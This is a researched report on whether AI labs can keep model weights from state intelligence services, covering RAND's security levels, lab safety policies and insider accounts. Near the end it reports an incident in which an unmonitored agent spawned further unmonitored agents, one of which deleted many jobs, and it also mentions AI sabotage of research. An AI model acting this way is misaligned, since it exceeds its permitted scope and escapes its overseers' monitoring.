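# Can AI labs stop top-tier states from stealing model weights? What insiders, officials and security experts have said, 2023 to 2026

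## What would it mean to stop a top-tier state from stealing an AI model?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. They make up most of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and hold nearly everything it has learned. Most frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, keep the weights of their best models secret. Since 2023, lab staff, officials and security experts have argued in public over whether the labs can protect these weights from the world's strongest intelligence services, such as those of China, Russia and the United States.

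Weights are a tempting target because they are expensive to produce but cost very little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would still need chips to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), but may be able to work out part of the architecture from the weights.

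A thief would also escape the developer's safeguards. A lab normally runs the model on machines it controls, where it can monitor what customers ask for and cut off those who abuse it. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once a thief has a copy on his own machines, the lab can't see how he uses it, and he can remove the refusals with some further training. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that at this point there is "almost nothing to stop" the abuse. Tricking a model with clever prompts is a much smaller problem. It may produce unsafe behaviour for a while, but it doesn't give anyone a fully unconstrained copy, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July of that year. A lab can also fix a weakness to prompts, but it can't recall stolen weights.

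Labs release better models every few months, but Nevo said a stolen one can stay useful, depending on what the thief wants. A country trying to catch up could still gain years, and someone who wants to do one terrible thing needs only a model good enough to help.

A lab could lock a model's weights in a vault only if it never meant to use the model. To produce even a single word, the chips have to do arithmetic with the weights, so the weights must be in the chips' working memory. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and one chip's fast memory holds only a fraction of that, so the operator spreads them over many chips. To serve millions of customers at once, the operator runs many such groups side by side. Nevo and colleagues list five settings in which a lab may have to protect a model: training, research, the lab's own internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's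 premises. All five require the weights in usable form.

The size of the weights helps the defender, because moving terabytes out of a building is easier to notice or block than moving a short document. Research ideas are harder to protect because an engineer can remember them, so a lab that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose its ideas. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without taking its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers, a practice called distillation.

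### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

No system is secure against every attacker, so calling weights "secure" means little without naming the attacker. Much of the debate now uses terms from Nevo and colleagues, who sorted attacking operations into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

| | Attacker | Defence |
|---|---|---|
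| 1 | OC1: an amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateurs |
| 2 | OC2: a capable professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professional attempts |
| 3 | OC3: about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with access | SL3: likely to stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
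| 4 | OC4: about 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the backing of a state | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations by leading state services |
| 5 | OC5: about 1,000 experts with years, up to $1 billion and the full powers of a state | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states |

The last row, OC5, is what people usually have in mind when they call the problem hopeless. An OC5 operation has the strength of roughly 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They hack, recruit human sources and carry out physical operations, using access and infrastructure that their state has developed over decades. They may spend years and up to $1 billion on a single target. By comparison, the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for all its cyber operations in 2020, according to the RAND team.

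States also have powers that no criminal gang can buy. A state can protect its people from prosecution when they break laws, intercept traffic on communications networks, and pass laws that help its hackers. Nevo described a Chinese regulation that requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the software flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hacking units. Many of those flaws will be zero-days, which the people who could fix them don't yet know about.

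Even the strongest states mount only a handful of OC5 operations. Their routine operations are OC4, and the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of these a year. Whether labs can stop China therefore depends on which kind of operation they face. A lab at SL4 would probably withstand most of what Chinese services do in an ordinary year, but it might still lose its weights if Beijing made them one of its few top priorities. Whether Beijing would do so is a question about Chinese politics, on which a lab's security team has no special insight.

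The definitions are also modest. Nevo and colleagues qualify SL4 with "likely" and "most", and for SL5 they say only that one could plausibly claim such protection. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, is more precise. He counts a lab as having reached a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker to steal the weights in under two months. Repeated attempts would raise the risk of theft. If ten independent attempts each had a 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 40 percent of the time.

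The RAND analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. The team thinks labs would have a significantly harder time in countries whose own intelligence services operate against domestic companies.

### Now, ever, and at what price

Suppose a lab's head of security says, "We can't keep our weights from China." The quote is invented, but similar claims are common, and it could mean at least three things.

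She may be talking about her company's current defences. In that case, an inspector with enough access could check whether she is right, and her statement would be compatible with a plan to fix the problem by 2030. Nevo and colleagues made this kind of claim in 2024, when they wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" with the tools that existed then. They were referring only to models that interact with the internet, which include nearly every model that earns money.

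She may instead mean that no lab ever could. This is a much broader claim about the limits of security, and inspecting one company can't establish it. If it's true, heavy spending on protection can only delay theft, and governments should plan for rivals to have every important model. Some of the people the RAND team interviewed roughly agreed, saying that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo himself thinks this is overstated, since states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. His team suggested that the missing defences might take about five years to develop and deploy, an estimate that assumes they are possible.

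Or she may mean that the company could do it but won't, because it would have to give up too much. According to Nevo and colleagues, SL4 already requires significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than lower levels do. SL5 would mean, among much else, cutting stored weights off from the outside world entirely. A lab that did this alone might fall behind competitors that didn't. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the task as reaching SL5 while maintaining productivity and national competitiveness. On this reading, "can't" refers to money and competition, and a government could make the claim false by paying for the security or imposing the same rules on every lab.

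Speakers often switch between these meanings without noticing, and listeners tend to hear whichever one suits them. People with different aims could all quote her sentence accurately. Someone who wants the labs to slow down can use it as proof that they are reckless today, an opponent of security rules may take it to mean that the rules would be pointless, and someone seeking a subsidy may prefer to read it as a statement about price.

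If no lab could ever be safe, then none is safe now and the price of security doesn't matter. But weak defences today are little evidence of what is possible. This matters because evidence about today is much easier to find than evidence about what is possible or what it would cost. Dean, for instance, put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in late 2024 and thought Google might be at SL3, but those estimates don't show how secure the labs could become.

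### What the public record contains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, by a state or anyone else, as of December 2025. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still discussed weight theft as a risk, describing what adversaries "could" gain, but it is a research agenda, not a record of incidents.

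The wording leaves out two well-known leaks. In 2023 somebody published the weights of Meta's Llama model, which Nevo says the company had been sharing with more or less anyone who asked. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted one of the French company's models online. Neither company was guarding its model closely, and nobody has suggested that a state was involved. The leaks show that companies can't recall weights once they are public, but they are poor evidence about whether a lab that was trying hard to protect its weights could stop an intelligence service.

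In Dean's forecast, a scenario written in April 2025, China steals the best American model in early 2027.

The lack of known thefts offers only limited reassurance, because a state that stole weights would have every reason to keep quiet and the lab might not know. Many of the national security experts whom the RAND team consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The SolarWinds break-in, which did become public, began in 2019 and gave a Russian espionage group access to more than 200 chosen organisations, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Nevo cited an estimate that the group had about 14 months before anyone caught it.

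The record is weak evidence in the other direction too. If no state has yet made a top-priority attempt on a frontier lab, the lack of a theft doesn't show how well the defences would hold up. Outsiders can't tell whether the labs have had good security, been lucky or been robbed without noticing, so they have to rely heavily on what informed people say.

### Who is speaking, and in what form

Those people are current and former lab staff, serving and former government officials, and security researchers, including authors at think tanks. These groups overlap. The RAND team's 32 interviewees included 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The experts it thanks by name include Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House. A lab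 executive and a think-tank author who agree that SL5 is out of reach for now may therefore not have reached that view independently.

The form of a statement also matters. A formal policy, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic first published in September 2023, is the company's official position, and outsiders can hold the company to it. It's a poor guide to what anyone there privately believes, because a company will promise only what it is prepared to defend in public. A signed article gives one person's considered view, with that person's reputation behind it. The author has had time to get the details right, though an employer may have influenced them.

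Interviews are less precise than written reports, because people round things off and say more in conversation than they would write down. In the RAND report, an OC4 operation involves about 100 people and an OC5 operation about 1,000, but Nevo spoke of "hundreds" and "thousands" in his podcast interview. The difference does no harm here because the written definition takes precedence. An official's offhand remark on a panel calls for more caution if no document backs it up.

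Anonymous remarks are the hardest to weigh. They are valuable because an unnamed lab employee can say that the company's security is bad without risking her job. But nobody outside can check what she was in a position to see, or whether she holds a grudge. Surveys that report only totals have a milder form of this problem. Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, which showed strong agreement on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He took this as a sign that current security falls far short of what it would take to stop a state. He may well be right, but people who attend workshops on AI security are probably more worried about it than most of their profession.

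## What do the companies' own policies promise against state attackers?

Most frontier labs have published safety policies in which they promise to guard their models better as the models' capabilities become more dangerous. The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has been the most explicit about which attackers it means to stop and which it doesn't. Its promises about state attackers grew firmer for two years, but in 2026 it turned the most demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

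### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, Anthropic committed in *Frontier Model Security* to some basic measures, including two-party control, which prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. It also suggested that governments require such measures in their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. Because many labs rent computing power from the big American cloud providers, Anthropic expected these contract terms to work almost like a law for the whole market. It also said that more capable models would need stronger protection.

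Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. At ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states, but it did not promise to keep states out.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, replacing lists of required controls with outcomes it had to achieve and specifying which attackers ASL-3 had to stop. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. At the higher of these two, where AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, Anthropic committed to at least ASL-4 security, which it described as protection against weight theft by state-level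 adversaries. Nobody had yet built a model that reached that threshold.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers that ASL-3 covers. It had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a state has recruited or coerced. The new version excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic's reasons are still in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It said the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people with little training using a model without safeguards. In its view, they were more likely to get one through a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards than through theft, and few employees were in a position to steal the weights anyway. It said the research danger came from AI systems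 sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

This reasoning is sound if the thief keeps the weights private, but weaker if he publishes them, as the customer's employee did with Mistral's model, because a leaked copy would reach as many people as a shared trick would.

ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than it sounds, because Anthropic defines them by access rather than skill. Anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. A "basic" insider has no access, standing or temporary. ASL-3 therefore does not promise protection against the employees who could most easily take the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, should already stop an insider with access, so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on this point despite the matching number.

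### What ASL-3 covers

Later in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. It hadn't established that the model needed this protection, but it couldn't rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the full standard, which requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. It covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, basic insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

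Anthropic left out state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider. It also left out roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Its stated reason was that further testing should confirm the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. For example, if a model is dangerous because it helps beginners, a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from it.

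That covers weapons, but it doesn't address a state that wants the model for its commercial or military value, or to catch up in AI. ASL-3 was a standard for preventing catastrophes with a particular kind of model. Anthropic never presented it as an answer to economic espionage by China, so "ASL-3 protected" isn't a claim by the company that a model is safe from Beijing.

To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. The one it considered most unusual limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a frontier model's weights are so large, a tight limit gives the security team more time to notice a theft. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks. The standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security, and the company reported 5.2 percent,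 including people in "security-adjacent" roles.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic probably fell short of even this standard. A lab's weights are at most as secure as the cloud companies that host them, and a cloud company could in principle spy on its own customer. ASL-3 is meant to protect against corporate spies, and the writer thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand spying by a host. Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the post, but the writer wasn't sure how to interpret it. Anthropic's ASL-3 report does require hosting partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but Anthropic depends on the partners to carry them out. Readers also disagreed about whether the May 2025 exclusions already ruled out this case.

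### Why version 3 separated plans from recommendations

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed it not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do and, separately, the steps the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide steps that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

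The justification is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but each loses by acting alone. If Anthropic stopped training for a year to rebuild its security while less careful rivals carried on, the rivals would take the lead and set the pace for everyone. Anthropic would lose its customers and its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world would still face the risk, now from companies with weaker protections. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

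Anthropic's recommendations to industry cover state attackers more fully than ASL-3 did, and they remain in version 3.4, in force since July 2026. They apply at two capability thresholds. At the first, AI can replace the rare experts now needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. At the second, AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, though Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. At the second threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that stealing the weights would not make any group, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and it names the same level for the weapons threshold.

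SL4 may not be enough, because it isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a state might give top priority to stealing a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic says security should match the strongest plausible attacker, which could require more than SL4, but SL4 is the level it names.

It also included a way to lower the requirement. Countries or companies bound by a credible safety regime covering the industry "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The reasoning is that theft is dangerous because the thief might use the model without safeguards. If Chinese developers were under the same enforced rules as American ones, a copy they stole would add much less danger. A treaty could then reduce the amount of security labs need.

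The clause depends heavily on the word "credible". A government could accept safety rules for AI and still steal models for their military or commercial value. The victim's own government would still see that theft as harmful, even if the thief had agreed to rules on bioweapons. Other countries would also have to check that the state was following the rules, including on computers they might not know existed. Until such a regime exists, the clause doesn't exempt any company from defending against any attacker.

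### "Moonshots" and the April 2026 hardening effort

For the stage when AI automates research, Anthropic did promise to fund and complete its own "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to reach unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Because the promise is only to do research, Anthropic could keep it in full and still have weights that a top-tier state could steal.

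Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with dates, records that the company had chosen two projects by 2 April 2026. One was a mock research environment under extreme security, cut off from outside networks. The other aimed to prove that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, so that nobody can tamper with them unnoticed.

In early April Anthropic also began a much larger effort on ordinary security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives three reasons. Claude Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were running autonomous AI agents on a scale that older access controls couldn't handle. The company was also adding infrastructure so quickly that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

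Anthropic gave the effort priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also retired old systems and improved its detection of unusual behaviour on its machines.

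These measures are useful, and blocking outgoing traffic by default is directly relevant to preventing theft. They also show how much Anthropic still lacked after running ASL-3 for almost a year. Anthropic didn't claim that the effort brought it to SL4. The figure of 150 engineers doesn't show how much work went into security, because it also covers reliability and privacy, and Anthropic hasn't said how the engineers divided their time.

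On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the moonshots from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on general hardening. It also reported that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. RAND had made isolating stored weights a requirement of SL5, so if Anthropic was right, SL5 would probably come too late.

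By October the company was more hopeful. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and was running work in it to measure how much productivity this lost. It planned to put some models into real use in isolated environments "in the near future". But it had not focused on equally strong physical security, which it would need against a state that can send people as well as hackers.

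Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of its broad programme of security improvements by 1 July 2027. If the early forecast is right, Anthropic could have its most valuable model yet before it finishes the improvements.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February covered weight security in about two pages of an appendix. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, runs to 186 pages, describes the company's position as of 15 July, and also covers weight security in an appendix.

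In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its defences wouldn't stop the strongest attackers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, the company again put sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-day flaws out of scope. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for stopping them.

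This is a stronger admission than the one in 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks, saying that defending against them was unnecessary because its model wouldn't help states do much more harm. In August 2026 it said that nobody in the industry could defend against them. Its claim deserves a lot of weight where it concerns Anthropic's own defences, but less where it concerns rivals, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect. The claim is about the present and doesn't imply that such a defence will always be impossible.

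Anthropic also expects the task to get harder. As the company expands, it runs its models on new computers from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to attack. Models are also improving faster than defences, so attackers, who can use AI themselves, are gaining on defenders.

The last reason is that Anthropic has been making distillation harder, by checking customers more carefully and rewriting the parts of the output that would be most useful to a copier. Each obstacle makes theft more attractive by comparison with this legitimate route. How much more attractive is hard to say, because a state might prefer to have the weights even if distillation were free.

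The appendix lists ten security controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but redacted the caveats and didn't identify which six. This sensibly avoids helping attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether a listed control is working fully or has large exceptions.

The report also describes an episode that is a reason for caution. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent launched other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Nobody took any weights, but staff found out because of the deletions, which a spy with similar access would have been careful to avoid.

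In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but objected strongly to the scope of its security. The company had revealed an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than anything it sells. Mowshowitz thought Model 2 was probably the best model in the world and that its theft would be "extremely bad". Yet Anthropic was protecting it under ASL-3, a security standard that does not cover attacks by states.

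### What the other companies commit to

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published comparable policies in 2025. Companies often revise these policies, so each description below applies to the version named.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 follows RAND's scale most closely. It recommends security at roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google attached SL4 to automated research a year before Anthropic did. Like Anthropic, it cautioned that one company's security does much less good if others don't follow.

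OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has no equivalent ranking of attackers. A model that reaches "High" capability must have "High" security, which OpenAI defines through practices such as threat modelling, access management and audits. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for models with "Critical" capability, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. In an older statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said that customers reach its best models only through an online interface, so the weights "remain controlled". The interface keeps the weights from customers, but the statement says little about intelligence services.

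In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to restrict access to its riskiest models and to protect them against hacking and theft. For the most dangerous category, it promises this only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which Meta itself decides. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says more specifically in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information, but that sentence does not mention states, presumably on purpose.

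| Company | Document | Date | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard (still in use in August 2026) | May 2025 | Criminals, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, untargeted state campaigns | States targeting the company, insiders with access, about ten very strong non-state groups |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, recommendations to industry | July 2026 | Top-tier states, once AI automates research (roughly SL4) | Members of a credible shared safety regime |
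| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | February 2025 | From professional hackers (SL2) to most standard state operations (SL4), depending on the model | Top-priority state operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | No ranking of attackers | None named |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Hackers and thieves in general, for high-risk models | None named |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication |

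OpenAI and Meta named no excluded attackers because they didn't say which attackers they would stop, so a blank in the last column doesn't mean that a company is better protected. Anthropic looks worse in the table partly because it was more precise.

### Does the collective-action argument hold?

The argument has force for weight security because a thief needs only one victim. Suppose three labs have equally good models, and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing each lab's model in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the state has about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one model. If one lab spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5 percent, that chance falls only to about 76 percent. If all three do the same, it falls to about 14 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a lab might hesitate to pay for strong security if the others don't.

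The argument is much weaker for a lab that is ahead. If no other lab can match its model, cutting its own risk of theft from 50 to 5 percent cuts the total risk of that model being stolen by the same amount. Anthropic accepts this in principle. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its close competitors can show strong safety measures.

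These conditions are demanding, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Labs keep their best work secret, so a company that leads by six months may believe it leads by two. Such doubt favours carrying on over delaying. The promise to delay also does not cover a lab with a smaller lead, or a model just below the threshold, even though a rival state might value either very highly.

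The argument also treats security as more of a public good than it is. A lab that loses its weights loses an asset worth billions and perhaps its customers' trust, so it has its own reasons to protect them. In the April effort, Anthropic paused most new features and moved engineers away from products without waiting for any competitor to do the same. That doesn't prove it could tolerate the slowdown from pursuing SL4 alone, which would probably last years, whereas the April effort lasted a few months for most teams. But it shows that one company will do more by itself than the argument suggests, though nobody outside knows how much more.

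Mowshowitz also objects more generally to how readily companies relax these policies, which were meant to commit them in advance to doing Y if a model can do X. Such a promise matters most when it is hard to keep and the company has persuaded itself that the case is an exception. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they need a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is pending. He now expects Anthropic or any other lab that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold. On this view, the version 3 split removed the part of the policy that would have been hard to keep, before the situation meant to justify removing it had arisen.

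Anthropic's best reply is that a promise it wouldn't keep is worse than none, because governments might have relied on an ASL-4 pledge that the company would have dropped as soon as a rival pulled ahead. Anthropic now says openly that the weight security it recommends needs action by others, and it has asked governments to regulate frontier developers. Its Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, proposes obligations to test the most capable models, engage outside evaluators and disclose incidents. In August the company went further and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of the whole industry.

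Anthropic's rules partly limit its use of this argument. If it judges that systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must publish a comparison of its safeguards with theirs. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision. Anthropic rated every category of risk as low in the August report, so it hasn't yet had to make that comparison.

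## What have people inside the labs said in their own names?

Lab staff have often been blunter than their employers' policies, but many of them were talking about something other than weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aims to prevent weight theft, while people inside the labs, in interviews, essays and resignation posts, have worried at least as much about spies among their colleagues and about algorithmic secrets, the ideas and methods that let a company train a better model with the same computing power. A state could learn many of those secrets without stealing the weights, so a remark about one kind of theft is weak evidence about the other.

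### Jason Clinton and the weight file, 2023

Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer. He came from Google, where he had most recently led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser and worked on defence against "advanced persistent threats", according to Databricks' speaker profile, *Jason Clinton*. The security industry uses that term for skilled and patient attackers, many of whom work for states.

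In late 2023 Clinton told VentureBeat that he probably spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect a single file containing Claude's weights. Anthropic was putting more security resources into that file than into anything else. He said the company cared much more about keeping a powerful technology away from irresponsible people than about guarding valuable intellectual property. He worried about thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

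Clinton described Anthropic's efforts to VentureBeat but didn't say whether the company could keep a state out. He said the work was hard because qualified security engineers were scarce, AI security experts didn't exist yet, and new chips and computing clusters arrived so often that what was true one month had changed by the next. He also expected attackers to find software flaws far more easily within a year or two, so that everyone would have to install fixes daily instead of monthly.

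In 2023 he also had to protect the weights without getting in the way of the company's researchers, and he hoped to help them publish new work and make breakthroughs. In April 2026 Anthropic gave security priority over research where necessary, which suggests it could no longer fully do both.

### Warnings from former staff, 2024

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, gave a talk in February 2024 titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He recalled that so few people worked on the problem in the early days that he found it a "very nervous place to be emotionally". By the time of the talk, Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen under Clinton, and the company planned to double it soon.

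Ladish still thought the labs were behind, but he thought they could solve the problem with help from government. His title is therefore a claim about how quickly the labs were securing their weights, and it would be out of date if they had sped up enough since then. When he published the talk about five months later, he added that his comments on Anthropic reflected an outsider's understanding and left out recent changes to its security policy.

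Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that spring, gave a much harsher warning in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that labs were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", meaning amateurs who use other people's hacking tools. He thought they were nowhere near ready for North Korea, let alone for China's Ministry of State Security at full strength. He complained that they compared their security with that of ordinary tech start-ups rather than major defence projects.

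Taken literally, Aschenbrenner's line about amateurs would put the labs at about SL1 on RAND's scale. Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 in late 2024, so Aschenbrenner was probably exaggerating. But his main point doesn't depend on the exaggeration, because a lab at SL2 would be just as helpless against the Chinese ministry.

He also argued that the labs couldn't wait a few years to improve their security. He accepted that the theft of GPT-4's weights wouldn't matter much, because a better model would soon replace it. The weights that matter are those of a future model that can do most human intellectual work, but he believed the labs were already discovering the methods for building it. If China learned those methods in 2024, it could use them to train its own system later, and even perfect protection of the final weights wouldn't prevent that.

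Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about the labs' security at the time, but he didn't think protecting model weights from states was impossible. He wanted isolated data centres with military-grade physical security, strict vetting of staff and far tighter internal controls. He thought this would take years to prepare and that private companies couldn't manage it without the US government.

### Why did OpenAI fire Aschenbrenner?

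Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether his security warnings led the company to fire him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo criticising the company's security, and that HR gave him a formal warning after he took his concerns to the board. OpenAI later fired him for sharing a document with outsiders that it said contained sensitive information, which he denies. He says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

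OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated his concerns, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. Her statement appears in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article.

Outsiders can't settle this from the two accounts. Even if OpenAI punished him for the memo, that wouldn't show that he was right. But it might discourage other employees from speaking up, and the public would then hear fewer warnings than staff want to give.

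The same article revealed that in early 2023 a hacker had taken details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, but hadn't reached the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024) recounts that executives told staff and the board but not the police, because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI told TechRepublic it had fixed the underlying problem. Bourgeois added that this happened before Aschenbrenner joined.

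The break-in supports his claim that design secrets were easier to steal than they should have been. It doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights. If the executives were right about the hacker, it is also weak evidence of how a state would have fared, though it is still worrying that an attacker with fewer resources got in.

### What defenders of the labs said in 2024

Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. He also defended hiring foreign staff, whom some critics saw as a risk. He argued that OpenAI needed the best people in the world and would have to work out how to manage the risk.

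A lab that hired only citizens with security clearances would have fewer potential spies, but it would also lose many of the researchers who keep it ahead. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, losing them could do more harm than the theft the rule prevented. Nobody has published the numbers needed to compare the two, such as how many employees a foreign service has recruited. The rule would also remove only part of the risk, because citizens can sell secrets too.

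Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper that if someone stole the designs of the company's latest technology, it would probably not do great harm to society. She said the theft might help a bad actor in the future, but that this was speculative.

Aschenbrenner had conceded much the same about GPT-4's weights. He disagreed with her about designs, which he thought would keep their value long after a particular model became obsolete. She was talking about models from 2024, and Anthropic's later policies treat stronger models as far more dangerous to lose, so her remark doesn't show what the company would think of a theft today.

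### Mark Zuckerberg's case for open models, July 2024

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew a very different conclusion from the same weakness. In his open letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he defended Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights for anyone to download. He thought that keeping American models secret, as some people wanted, wouldn't keep them from China.

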